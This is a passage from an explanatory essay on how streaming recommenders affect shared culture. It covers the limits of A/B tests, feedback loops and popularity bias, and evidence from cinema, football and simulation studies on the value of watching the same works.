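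A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

### Tastes that take years to form

Even with separate populations, an experiment could end too soon to show how exposure changes taste. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a model from the *Journal of Cultural Economics* (2026) in which people learn to like a style by hearing it and tire of it if they hear it too often. Psychologists have found this inverted U in many settings. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites a review of 268 curves from 81 articles in which liking rose with exposure and then levelled off or fell.

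Suppose a listener would rate an unfamiliar genre 3 out of 10 on first hearing and 8 after fifty hearings, while their usual music gets a 6. A two-week test might include only five hearings, so engineers would see the genre do worse than the usual music and stop recommending it.

Two kinds of recommender go wrong in Knight's model. One accounts for the curve but optimises only for the short term, so it explores too little. The other treats engagement as a fixed measure of quality. It ends up accurately predicting behaviour that its own recommendations have caused, which Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium. This second recommender eventually stops exploring altogether, according to *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026). In 1,000 simulated trials, Knight found that moderate random error in the recommendations improved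 long-run satisfaction, while too much made it worse. Moderate error gave listeners a rest from overplayed favourites and let them develop a taste for unfamiliar styles.

The model contains no data on real subscribers. In *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, Salvador (2026) points out that the model does not establish that Netflix or Spotify has become stale. Knight's main example is also hypothetical. An algorithm that controlled all music discovery in 1978 would have tested hip-hop on disco and funk fans and dropped it because engagement was low. But Knight also notes that black radio avoided hip-hop for years, and it still became America's top-selling genre. So the effect of such an algorithm depends a lot on whether people have other ways to hear new music.

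If taste developed only through a person's own listening, a years-long test on individual users could detect the change, though Dolan notes that tests this long are generally impractical for technology companies. Salvador reports that Spotify's researchers have used early signals to predict whether listeners will stay with a new podcast for two months, but Knight's model spans years. In *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) propose a model where taste depends on social influence and institutional gatekeepers as well as on exposure and algorithms. If they are right, a listener whose friends all have the old recommender might never acquire the new taste, however long the test lasts.

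### Works made to suit the recommender

Both groups in an A/B test choose from the same catalogue, so the test cannot detect a change in what artists and studios make. Producers also have little reason to adapt to a version of the recommender that reaches 1% of users.

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models how recommendations affect creators' incentive to make good work. An algorithm that shows viewers everything in their favourite category, regardless of quality, maximises relevance, but creators gain nothing from effort and quality collapses. Requiring a minimum quality for exposure gives them a reason to try. It may even be worthwhile for the platform to show some content to people for whom it isn't worth the time, because the extra audience encourages creators to make better work for those who value it more. In an experiment on individual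 users, the people shown that content would look worse off, and the comparison would miss the benefit of the better work, which would come later and reach both the treatment and control groups.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes creators moving towards formats and topics that generate high engagement. Zheng and Zhao report what may be a smaller adaptation of this kind. A thumbnail redesign had no significant effect in A/B tests before either of its two launches, but key metrics rose after both. They suggest that creators had updated their images to fit the new format. They don't give the size of the increase, which might have had other causes.

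The best-measured change is in the length of songs. Spotify pays for any play of a song that lasts more than 30 seconds, whatever the song's length, so record labels gain from short songs that people play often. In *Playing to the Algorithm*, Schnidman (2026) uses a model to estimate that if Spotify's recommendations were random, new songs would be 8 seconds longer on average, but fewer would be released and consumers would be about 2% worse off.

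In a 2024 draft, Schnidman found that listeners were more likely to play longer songs, while the recommender was more likely to suggest shorter ones. Labels responded by releasing shorter songs. The draft also compared the lengths of hits on Billboard's Hot 100, the main American singles chart, across 84 years. Hits became 12 seconds shorter when streaming arrived and another 24 seconds shorter when Spotify's recommenders arrived, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of recommenders from that of other changes at the time. The estimate of 8 seconds comes from a model that tries to isolate the recommenders' effect. It was the same in both versions of the paper, although the estimated fixed cost of a Top 200 song rose from $80,000 to $1.9 million and the estimated welfare loss fell from 4% to 2%.

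Recommenders are probably only part of the reason songs have become shorter. *Why Songs Seem Shorter* (Chien, 2025) reports that songs in Spotify's charts averaged about three minutes in 2024, 30 seconds less than in 2019. But songs of two and a half minutes were normal in the early to mid twentieth century, partly because of the limits of 78 rpm records, and hits grew longer in the age of the CD. Chien also points to the influence of hip-hop and to royalty rules, which would favour short songs even without a recommender.

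### Does retention already capture the value of sharing?

A company could argue, with some justification, that it doesn't need to measure shared culture separately. If people enjoy talking about a show, they will keep their subscriptions, which will raise retention.

In a version of the earlier example with many users, a private title is worth 1 to its user. Title X is worth 0.8, plus 0.5 times the share of users who also have it, because people like to talk about what they watch. Everyone starts with a private title, and the company tests X by giving it to 1% of users instead. X is worth only 0.805 to them, so they are worse off and perhaps more likely to cancel. The company drops the idea, although X would be worth 1.3 to every user if everyone had it.

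If everyone already has X and the company moves 1% of users to private titles, the value those users get falls from 1.3 to 1, and their retention may well fall too. A test on individual users can therefore detect what someone gains by joining an existing audience or loses by leaving it, but not the value of an audience that doesn't exist yet or what one person's viewing is worth to everyone else.

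That effect on everyone else can reverse the result. Suppose again that everyone has X, worth 1.3 to each user, and that a better recommender finds private titles worth 1.4 for 60% of users but nothing better than X for the other 40%. In a test on 1% of users, the treated group gains about 0.06 on average, so the company launches the new version. X then loses 60% of its audience and is worth only 1.0 to those who still watch it. The average over all users falls from 1.30 to 1.24.

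The weight of 0.5 is invented. If it were below about 0.43, the launch would make users better off on average. The results of the 1% test would support the launch either way.

Retention might fall after such a launch, but the company would struggle to tell this apart from the effect of a price rise or a weak season of new shows. Many subscribers would also stay even if they enjoyed the service a little less. And retention excludes people who don't subscribe, such as a subscriber's colleague who used to watch the same show on another service.

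Ordinary experiments can find some effects on conversation, because these occur within one person. Lee and Johar (2026), in *The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment on Engagement*, ran eleven experiments involving platforms such as Spotify and TikTok. When content seemed tailored to them, people with a weak attachment to music or short videos became keener to discuss the subject, because they enjoyed it more. People with a strong attachment became less keen, apparently because they felt less sure of their knowledge of the field. But these experiments measured people's intention to talk, not whether they had watched the same things as their friends.

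### Better experiments

Companies have several alternatives to a short test on individual users. How much each can detect depends on the channel:

| | Short test by user | Long test by user | Short test by region | Long test by region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and charts | no | no | mostly | mostly |
| Shared training data | no | no | partly | partly |
| Slow changes in taste | no | partly | no | mostly |
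| Responses by producers | no | no | no | local producers only |

**Randomising by region** comes closest to Music Lab, since most people's friends and local charts are in the same region. But songs are often popular across borders. In the 2024 draft, Schnidman mapped which countries had the same songs in Spotify's top 200 and found one cluster of Spanish-speaking countries and another containing the rest of the world, with English-speaking, Nordic and East Asian groups inside it. If a test treated Ireland but not Britain, its effects would therefore spread heavily between them. Treating whole language groups would reduce this problem, but there are few of them. With six regions, three on each version, there are only 20 ways to assign the versions, so even the most clear-cut result would occur by chance one time in 20. Randomising communities within a country would provide more units, but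 the effects would spread more between them.

Brennan and colleagues simulated this kind of design and two others. One trains each algorithm only on its own users' data. This blocks the data channel, but users still talk to each other, and both algorithms have less data to learn from. The other also splits the catalogue, so that each group can see only its own half of the items. Splitting the catalogue as well removed the most bias in the main simulation, while randomising by group removed the least. However, a split catalogue would be a poor way to measure overlap, because having fewer items to choose from pushes people towards the same titles.

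Long holdbacks keep some users on an old version while everyone else gets the updates. Aridor and colleagues ran one for 60 days, and Netflix periodically runs them on a small fraction of its members. A longer holdback could reveal gradual changes in individual habits. But the held-back users still live among people who have the new version, and they choose from a catalogue that producers make for those people.

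**Staggered launches** give the new version to a growing share of users in steps. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage with a 50/50 split and checking whether the estimated effect grows. This check would miss the problem in the word-of-mouth example, where the gap is 20 points at every stage. Analysts would also have to look at the group with the old version, where viewing rises from 20.2% to 30%. Li and colleagues suggest watching the average over all users. If it falls as more people get the algorithm that looked better in the test, that algorithm is probably the worse one. Both checks can mislead if something else happens between stages, such as the release of a big hit. Launching in regions in random order helps, because analysts can use the regions still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the new version.

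A company can also switch all its users back and forth between versions, so that everyone has the same version at any one time. Li and colleagues warn that effects carry over from one period to the next. For example, someone might buy a product because of a recommendation from the previous period. This problem seems especially serious for culture, since people keep liking and discussing what they discovered under the other version.

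These designs reveal little about how global producers respond. A Danish studio might adapt to a new recommender in Denmark, but Hollywood studios probably wouldn't. To study those responses, researchers have to rely on models like Schnidman's or on comparisons before and after a worldwide launch.

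## Why it can matter that people watch and hear the same things

Even a perfect experiment would only show how much a recommender changes overlap. Whether the change is good or bad depends on what people gain and give up by watching and hearing the same things. The economic argument is that people enjoy many works more when others have seen them too. Scholars of public broadcasting add that a democracy needs some shared culture, whether or not viewers would choose it for themselves.

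### Two friends and a comedy

Ana and Ben each have time for one film this week. Ana's favourite would be a western and Ben's a thriller, and both have the same second choice, a comedy. A favourite is worth 10 to the person who watches it. The comedy is worth 8, plus another 4 if both watch it, because they can then talk about it. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Ben watches the comedy | Ben watches the thriller |
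|---|---|---|
| **Ana watches the comedy** | 12, 12 | 8, 10 |
| **Ana watches the western** | 10, 8 | 10, 10 |

A recommender that predicts how much each person would enjoy each film, without counting the value of watching the same one, gives Ana the western and Ben the thriller. Each gets their best individual match, worth 10, but each could have had 12 if they had watched the same film.

Economists call this kind of side effect an externality. Ben's choice affects Ana's welfare, but his score doesn't include that effect. *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* applies the idea to recommenders, and cites Pattie Maes, who created one of the first, as saying that people want to see a film partly because everyone else is talking about it. The result depends on the numbers, and if talking about the comedy were worth less than 2, Ana and Ben would be better off with their favourites.

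Ana can't get to 12 alone, because she gets only 8 if she picks the comedy and Ben doesn't. If *p* is the chance that Ben picks it, Ana gains by picking it only when

$$8 + 4p > 10, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

*Solidarity in Consumption* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 2000) illustrates the same problem with two people who could get up at night to watch a full moon. Watching together is worth 5 to each of them, sleeping is worth 4 and watching alone is worth 3. Neither wants to go back to bed while the other is watching, but neither wants to get up alone, so both may stay in bed and get 4 instead of 5.

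Two people can coordinate through a short conversation, but a large group can't do so as easily. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think a government can sometimes help just by making an announcement, such as declaring a national holiday or publicising a television programme that would be valuable if most people watched it. Nobody has to enforce the result, because people want to join in once they expect others to.

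An announcement doesn't help when most of the benefit goes to someone else. Suppose Ana will watch the comedy whatever Ben does, and it is worth 10 to her, or 14 if Ben sees it too. Ben gets 10 from the thriller and 9 from the comedy, including the value of talking about it with Ana. Together they get 23 if Ben watches the comedy and 20 if he watches the thriller, but Ben prefers the thriller even when he knows this. Friends deal with such cases by taking turns to choose, but strangers can't, which is one reason Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest public subsidies for some programmes.

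Companies also have reasons to get people to choose the same things. *Advertising and Coordination in Markets with Consumption Scale Effects* models firms that use advertising to coordinate buyers when a product's value depends on how many people buy it. Pastine and Pastine (2002) suggest that the launch campaign for Windows 95 may have worked partly this way. A streaming service can similarly coordinate viewers by promoting one series to all its subscribers, so a market doesn't always produce too little shared viewing. But the service's revenue reflects only part of what shared viewing is worth to people.

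### Which works people want to share

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call a good like the comedy a solidarity good, meaning that its value rises as more people enjoy it. They distinguish several other kinds:

| Kind of good | Effect of other people's consumption on its value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary | none | a morning coffee |
| Solidarity | raises it | the Super Bowl |
| Exclusivity | lowers it | a remote beach house |
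| Demi-solidarity | raises it up to a point, then lowers it | a seminar |
| Partnership | raises it if particular people take part | a film for a couple |
| Fraternity | raises it if people of the right group take part, lowers it if others do | clothes with a meaning for insiders |

The same work can be a different kind of good for different people. A Jane Austen novel, for example, may be a solitary good for one reader and a solidarity good for a member of a Jane Austen society.

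People may enjoy watching or hearing the same things as others for several reasons. They can talk about the work afterwards, they feel less embarrassed about liking it, or they hope others will think well of them. Some like being part of a crowd, even if they never discuss the work with anyone. Only talking about the work requires people they meet to have watched or heard it too.

This makes an average overlap score hard to interpret. Overlap with strangers adds nothing to the value of a partnership good. Some solidarity goods stop gaining value once enough people share them. Viewers of a presidential debate, for example, may want to know that millions are watching without caring how many millions. A fall in average overlap could therefore do people great harm or none, depending on who is watching fewer of the same things.

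A cascade can also depend on a small number of early adopters. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit imagine a society of 3,000 people. Suppose 100 of them will take up a new work regardless of what others do. Another 400 will join once 100 people have it, 1,000 more once 500 have it, and the last 1,500 once 1,500 have it. The first 100 bring in the 400, which makes 500, and so on until everyone has it. If a recommender sent just one of the first 100 to something else, only 99 people would take up the work. Real thresholds are surely less tidy, but the example shows how a small change in recommendations could have a large effect on what people share.

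### Knowing that others are watching

Ana needs to think that Ben will probably watch the comedy, and Ben needs to think the same about Ana, so each has to guess what the other expects. They don't have to guess if the plan is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies exist largely to create common knowledge. Postrel gives the example of a president's inauguration in *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*. The content matters less than everyone watching knowing that everyone else is seeing it too.

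Chwe also applies the idea to television advertising, according to a blog post by Nyhan (2005). Companies that sell products such as cars, trainers and beer, whose buyers care what other people like, pay extra to advertise on popular shows, where each viewer knows that many others have seen the same advertisement. Apple introduced the Macintosh during the Super Bowl, which creates more common knowledge than any other event on American television. But advertisers may also pay more for a huge audience because it includes people who watch little else.

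More direct evidence comes from an experiment in a Mexican village with an audio soap opera that discouraged violence against women. According to an article about Chwe's book from CASBS, a social science centre at Stanford, the soap opera changed attitudes when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, but not when they listened privately. The experiment involved only 340 people in one village, and the loudspeaker's reach depended on the hills, so the people who could hear it may have differed from those who couldn't.

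People can see many of the same things on a streaming service without knowing it. If the service recommends the same series to ten million people, each on a private homepage, none of them can tell from their own screen that the others were shown it too. They may find out from friends, charts or the news, or the service could tell them.

### Cinema audiences and the weather

Films with a big opening weekend usually go on to sell well, but that could be because they are better films. To find out whether an audience itself attracts more viewers, researchers need openings that were large or small by chance. Gilchrist and Sands (2016) used the weather for this in *Something to Talk About*. People skip the cinema when the weather is unexpectedly pleasant, so a film that opens on such a weekend loses viewers for a reason unrelated to its quality.

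"Something to Talk About: Social Spillovers in Movie Consumption" examines 1,381 films that opened widely in American cinemas between 2002 and 2012. After adjusting for the season, the day of the week and holidays, the study used a statistical procedure to select the most useful of many weather measures, which was the share of cinemas where the day's highest temperature was between 75 and 80°F (24 to 27°C). It then estimated how gaining or losing viewers because of the weather affected a film's later audiences.

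Every 100 extra viewers on a film's opening weekend led to 114 more over the following five weekends, including 47 on the second weekend and 27 on the third. Cinemas' responses, such as adding screens, explained little of this increase.

Gilchrist and Sands explain the pattern with a model in which the value of a film to person *i* on weekend *w* is

$$U_{iw} = \alpha + \varepsilon_i + \lambda V_w$$

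Here *α* is the film's quality, *ε* is personal taste, *V* is the number of local people who have already seen the film, and *λ* is the strength of the preference for shared experience. The model predicts that each weekend's audience is *λ* times the previous one, and a *λ* of about 0.5 fits the estimates well. The model also includes the externality from the comedy example, since people who go on the opening weekend make the film more valuable to those who go later, but don't take this into account.

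Another explanation is that early viewers tell their friends which films are good. Moretti (2011), in *Social Learning and Peer Effects in Consumption*, analysed film sales as a result of such learning. If learning were the main cause, extra viewers should help good films more than bad ones, and should help low-budget films, which people know less about in advance, more than big productions. Gilchrist and Sands found neither pattern. One hundred extra viewers led to 124 more viewers for highly rated films and 122 for poorly rated ones, and to 88 more for low-budget films and 81 for big-budget ones. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out sizeable differences, so Gilchrist and Sands conclude only that a preference for shared experience is part of the explanation.

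The effect seems to be mostly local. Gilchrist and Sands used Google searches in five large metropolitan areas as a proxy for local audiences and found effects about as large as the national ones. This suggests that people care more about what their friends and neighbours have seen than about national box-office figures. The effect was nearly 50% stronger for films suitable for children than for films aimed at adults.

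Most of the extra viewers in the second weekend seem to have switched from other films. For every 100 viewers that new releases gained because of the weather, they gained 47 more the next weekend, while the films that opened that next weekend lost about 35, though the estimate of 35 is imprecise. If a taste for shared experience caused the switch, some people passed up a film they would otherwise have preferred, as Ana and Ben do when they choose the comedy.

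The results probably apply best to new series and albums that many people start in the same few weeks. They are less informative about old songs and films, which people find at different times. American cinemas typically got two new films a weekend, so friends often saw the same one without planning to. That is much less likely when they choose from a catalogue of thousands. Ticket sales also don't measure how much more people enjoyed a film because others had seen it.

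### African football and national identity

Shared experiences might also change how people see each other. Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2019) tested this in *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences*, using the results of national football teams in sub-Saharan Africa. They combined the dates of 69 official matches between 2002 and 2015 with data from Afrobarometer, a large opinion survey. More than 37,000 people in 25 countries had been interviewed within 15 days of a match. The researchers compared people interviewed before a match with people from the same country and language group interviewed after it. The interview dates had little to do with football, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

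After their national football team won, people were 37% less likely to feel more attached to their ethnic group than to their nation, and 30% more likely to trust other ethnic groups. Friendly matches had no such effect. People didn't become more trusting of the ruling party or more optimistic about the economy, which suggests that a good mood alone doesn't explain the change. The researchers also compared countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations with countries that narrowly missed out. Those that qualified had 9% fewer episodes of civil conflict in the following months.

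Delpeyrou and Bertoli (2024) challenged the result on conflict in a replication. They counted 41 errors in how the researchers had chosen their 109 cases, and found that the evidence was much weaker once these were corrected. Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2024) replied that most of the supposed errors were reasonable choices and that their key results survived the changes. Their *Correction to "Building Nations through Shared Experiences"* (Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante, 2024) lowers the 37% to 29% and the 9% to 8%, and leaves the 30% unchanged. The 29% fall is about four percentage points. The result on identity seems fairly solid, but the one on conflict is still in doubt.

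The football study's findings apply to streaming much less well than the cinema study's do. A cup match is live, people know the rest of the country is following it, and their nation is playing against another. A drama that people watch alone on different evenings has none of these features. Depetris-Chauvin told the American Economic Association that even football in the United States is different, because it is less popular there than in sub-Saharan Africa.

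Sharing an experience may not be enough on its own. Fans share a defeat as much as a victory, but the estimated effect of defeats was smaller and could have been due to chance. The correction narrows the difference between wins and other results, especially draws. The original paper also reported that victories had a stronger effect when the team was more ethnically diverse, which would suggest that people were responding to an example of cooperation, but this difference is not statistically significant in the corrected data.

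### The democratic case

Under the economic argument, sharing matters only if it makes someone better off. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit allow that the value of a shared experience may differ from how much people enjoy it. Educational television might be worth more to a society than its viewers' enjoyment suggests, and a silly, violent film that everyone enjoys together might be worth less.

Ferraro and colleagues make a case of this second kind. They base it on the principles of public service media, meaning broadcasters and platforms that are accountable to the public and often publicly funded. One member of the team, Georgina Born, has studied the BBC for more than two decades. They think three of these principles are especially relevant to recommender systems:

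- **Universality** means addressing the whole population and giving it some experiences in common.
- **Diversity** means offering works from and about many different groups.
- **Cultural citizenship** means taking part in a society's common and plural cultural life, with one's own culture recognised in it. It includes a right to "symbolic presence, dignifying representation".

A service can satisfy one of the first two principles without the other. If it recommends Nigerian films only to Nigerian families and Polish films only to Polish ones, its recommendations are diverse across the population, but each group sees only its own culture. If it recommends one Hollywood film to everybody, the experience is shared but not diverse. Ferraro and colleagues want people to encounter a variety of cultures together. The cultural theorist Stuart Hall similarly argued that the lives of ethnic minorities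 depend on how much the whole society knows about their experience, so access to their own music and films isn't enough.

They think music, films and books are well suited to this because these works engage people's emotions. They draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that emotion is part of ethical reasoning and that a compassionate citizenry needs access to varied cultural works. This goes beyond the usual worry about news, that citizens lack a common set of facts.

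Michael Warner, a theorist of publics, adds a further condition. In his view, a public forms when something such as a song or a film addresses a group of people who know that it addresses others as well. A million people who play the same song without knowing about each other don't yet form a public. Chwe's common knowledge involves a similar awareness, but for Chwe it helps people coordinate, while for Warner it is part of what makes them a public. A recommender that increases overlap without its users knowing would therefore not be enough to create one.

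The democratic case combines a value judgement with a causal claim. The value judgement is that a society owes its minorities recognition in its common culture, which someone could accept even if recognition changed nobody's attitudes. The causal claim is that people become more understanding when they encounter each other's culture. Ferraro and colleagues support this claim mainly with political theory. The football study offers some support for a related claim, but the people in it shared a victory for their own country, which is quite different from a film about someone else's life.

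### The case for variety

The main argument against aiming for more overlap is that people gain a lot from choice. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel studied recorded music in the 2000s, when digital technology made it much cheaper to release an album and the number of new releases roughly tripled. Labels had already been releasing the albums they thought most promising, but they are bad at predicting which music people will like, so some of the extra albums turned out to be among the best. Aguiar and Waldfogel therefore estimated that listeners gained far more from the extra albums than they would have if labels could predict success.

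Greater choice can also reverse the result for Ana and Ben. If a bigger catalogue includes a western that is worth 13 to Ana and a thriller that is worth 13 to Ben, each will prefer their own favourite to the comedy, even when they can talk about the comedy together.

One reply is that estimates of the gains from choice, when based on what each person buys, leave out what those purchases are worth to the buyer's friends. The gains could be real and still come with a loss that the estimates miss. Greater variety can also add to what people share, because an album that would never have come out in the 1990s can become a hit with millions. But none of this is evidence that the missing loss is large. The evidence from cinemas suggests that people value sharing enough to change which film they see, but it doesn't measure that value.

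Common cultures also used to exclude many people. For much of the twentieth century, public broadcasters assumed that their national audience was fairly homogeneous. Waldfogel has argued that markets can neglect minorities too when products are expensive to make, because companies then serve tastes that enough people share. Someone whose language or music never appeared on the main channels may have lost little when those channels became less dominant. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit warn that people who value a solidarity good benefit when others join in, so they may put pressure on those who don't want to, as has happened with religion. They think solitary and exclusivity goods help to protect pluralism and autonomy.

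Ferraro and colleagues would reply that diversity is part of what they want people to share, and that their proposal aims to correct the neglect of minority and non-Western works. This answers the charge that they want to bring back the old common culture, but part of the problem remains. People have limited time, so any set of works that a whole population knows will leave out most of its cultures, and someone has to decide which to include.

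What people share can also be harmful. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit list smoking, illegal drugs and dangerous driving among things some people enjoy more in company. Media can reinforce bad norms as well as good ones. In *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026) report giving radios to 1,600 women in Burkina Faso without previous access to mass media. Where stations broadcast their usual programmes, the radios reduced contraception use by 14% and reinforced traditional gender norms. Where the local station also ran a family planning campaign, the radios increased contraception use. The experiment tested access to radio and its content, and did not isolate the effect of sharing. Still, the results are a good reason to consider what people would watch and hear before trying to increase how much of it they share.

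Finally, people can share a lot in small groups. Twelve friends might follow an obscure anime series that almost nobody else watches. The series barely affects overlap in the whole population, but each of the twelve has eleven people to talk to about it. Someone who watches the most popular show in the country may know fewer people who care about that show. The cinema study partly supports this objection, because the effect of a larger audience was mostly local. If conversation is the main benefit of sharing, a recommender that splits a country into many close communities might do little harm, or even some good.

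Defenders of a broader common culture reply that small groups don't give strangers anything in common. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think widely shared experiences help people see each other as fellow citizens. Some groups also like their culture less once outsiders join in, as with fraternity goods, so strong ties within groups could come with weaker ties between them. This reply matters more for the democratic case than for the economic one, which only requires Ana and Ben to have seen the same film.

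## How recommendations can draw people toward the same works

Recommenders can give people more works in common, mainly through the feedback loop that strengthens popularity bias. A popular album generates more data, so the service recommends it more often. More people then play it, which generates more data.

Suppose two equally good albums have 60 and 40 plays. If the next 100 listeners chose for themselves, they would split evenly, and the leader's share of all plays would fall from 60% to 55%. Suppose instead that the service recommends whichever album is ahead, and 30 of the 100 listeners follow the recommendation while the other 70 split evenly. The leader gets 65 of the new plays, and its share rises to 62.5%. Its share keeps rising as more listeners arrive, but never passes 65%, because 70% of them still choose for themselves.

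A recommender that relies only on past plays can't recommend an album that nobody has played. Engineers call this the cold-start problem.

### How an early lead can last

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, turned the loop into a mathematical model. A group of similar customers choose one after another between two products, W and B. Left alone, each customer picks W with probability *p*. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts the suggestion with probability *r*. In the long run, W's share of sales settles at

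$$s = \begin{cases} p(1-r) + r & \text{if W stays ahead} \\ p(1-r) & \text{if B stays ahead} \end{cases}$$

W can stay ahead only if the first value is above one half, and B can stay ahead only if the second is below one half. Sometimes both are possible:

| W's share without recommendations (*p*) | Chance of accepting a recommendation (*r*) | W's possible long-run shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
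| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.70 or 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 or 0.35 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.89 or 0.14 |

In the third row, W ends up with 85% of sales about 73% of the time. The rest of the time, B gets ahead early and ends up with 65% of sales, although only 30% of customers would have chosen it for themselves. As in Music Lab, chance partly determines which product becomes the hit.

Without recommendations, the chance that two purchases are of the same product (the HHI) is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. It rises to about 75% if W wins and falls to about 55% if B wins, because B's win leaves sales more evenly split between the two products. In this example, the loop usually increases overlap, and the average across both outcomes is about 69%.

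The model covers only one group of customers with similar tastes, but a real collaborative filter serves many such groups. Suppose there are two large groups of equal size, everyone is indifferent between W and B, and half of all customers accept recommendations. Each group then ends up choosing one product 75% of the time and the other 25%. If both groups favour the same product, any two customers choose the same product 62.5% of the time, up from 50% without recommendations. If the groups favour different products, two customers still choose the same product 62.5% of the time within a group, but only 37.5% of the time across groups. The overall average is then 50%, the same as without recommendations. The same feedback loop can therefore produce either homogenisation or fragmentation, depending on whether the recommender learns from everyone together or from each group separately.

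### Discovering the same new things

Fleder and Hosanagar couldn't work out the effect of many overlapping groups with algebra, so they simulated it. They placed 50 customers and 50 products at random on a two-dimensional map, where customers preferred nearby products. At first each customer knew about six products on average, mostly mainstream ones near the centre. A recommendation made a customer permanently aware of a product and more likely to buy it on that occasion. In each of 1,000 simulations, customers chose first without recommendations and then with them.

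The basic recommender found the customers most similar to a person and suggested whatever those customers had bought most. A second version ranked products lower if they were popular with everybody. People in the industry told Fleder and Hosanagar that this was common practice.

| | No recommender | Basic recommender | Recommender that marks down hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
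| Products each person knows about | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each person buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

Under both recommenders, people learned about more products while sales became more concentrated. Under the second, people also bought a wider range of products, yet sales still became more concentrated in 83% of the simulations. A recommender can broaden one person's taste while the population's consumption narrows, because the products that are new to that person have already been bought by others with similar tastes. Fleder and Hosanagar also found that customers' purchases became more alike.

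The effect of a recommender depends on what people would have used instead. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave customers a list of the five bestsellers in place of a recommender, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.85, higher than under either recommender. Personalised recommendations therefore increase concentration if they replace unaided choice, but reduce it if they replace a bestseller list. This matters for streaming services, where the realistic alternative to a personalised homepage is often a page of hits. It partly explains why experiments at Spotify and Netflix have found that better personalisation spreads consumption more widely.

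The effect also depends on how often people return to the same thing. Most of the simulations allowed repeat purchases, which suits music better than films or books. When Fleder and Hosanagar ruled out repeats, the basic recommender still increased concentration, but the version that gives hits less weight could reduce it. Customers who wanted something new ignored suggestions they had already tried and accepted less obvious ones.

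Nine years later, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt published *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018). Algorithmic confounding occurs when engineers train a recommender on choices that earlier recommendations influenced, as in the popularity loop. Barlacchi and colleagues cite the paper among the simulations that showed how small initial biases can grow into large imbalances as users and algorithms adapt to each other. These early models help explain the mechanism, but they provide little evidence of the size of the effect on a modern service. Fleder and Hosanagar's model had only 50 customers, whose tastes came from a formula.

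### Simulations built on real histories

More recent work starts from records of what real people bought or played. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the purchase histories of American Amazon customers. In February 2026 the same five researchers and one new co-author published *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, which uses nearly the same model and adds listening histories from Last.fm. Because the two papers overlap so much, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

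Both simulations use six months of real data to set up the recommender, then run for two years. The real records determine which users are active each day and how many items they consume, and the model simulates which items they choose. The most important setting is the adoption rate, the share of choices that follow recommendations. At a rate of 80%, a user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items four times out of five. The rest of the time, the user picks from a set in which 40% of the items are currently popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites, and 20% are items the user has never tried. The recommender learns from these choices every month.

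| | October 2025 | February 2026, Amazon | February 2026, Last.fm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | 2,191 | 1,021 | 366 |
| **Items** | 1,561 product categories | 1,448 product categories | 9,254 artists |
| **Algorithms** | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| **Change in user similarity as adoption goes from 0% to 100%** | from –33% to +110% | more than doubles under three algorithms | from a slight fall to about +15% |

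User similarity here is the average Jaccard index over all pairs of users. The papers also use two Gini coefficients. The individual Gini measures how unevenly one person's purchases are spread over the items that person has bought, and the collective Gini measures how unevenly everyone's purchases are spread over all items. For both, a lower value means more diversity.

In the October simulation, going from no adoption to full adoption of the recommender lowered the individual Gini by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm. For most algorithms, the collective Gini rose, by up to 28%. Fleder and Hosanagar also found that individuals' choices became more varied while the population's choices overall became more concentrated.

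The algorithms differed widely in their effect on overlap. LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items, more than doubled similarity. By the end, it was recommending only the 20 most popular categories, and sales of everything else had stopped growing. Each list had 20 places, so everybody was choosing from practically the same list. NeuMF, a neural-network version of matrix factorisation, reduced similarity by a third. It was also the most accurate of the seven algorithms, so the service in this simulation could have avoided homogenisation without accepting worse predictions.

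The February paper supports this with a different set of algorithms. The three that made Amazon customers' purchases most alike were SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR. In tests before the simulation began, these had recommended only 2%, 4% and 7% of the catalogue, while each of the other five had recommended at least 39%. Accuracy scores would not have revealed this difference. BPR and another algorithm, NGCF, had similar accuracy, with NDCG scores of 0.25 and 0.23, but NGCF recommended five times as much of the catalogue. An engineer who looked only at NDCG would have chosen BPR, and customers' purchases would have become much more alike.

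Concentration also rose most under these three algorithms. With SpectralCF, the collective Gini went from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. At an adoption rate of 80%, coffee sold 36% more than at 20%, while electrical outlets sold 86% less.

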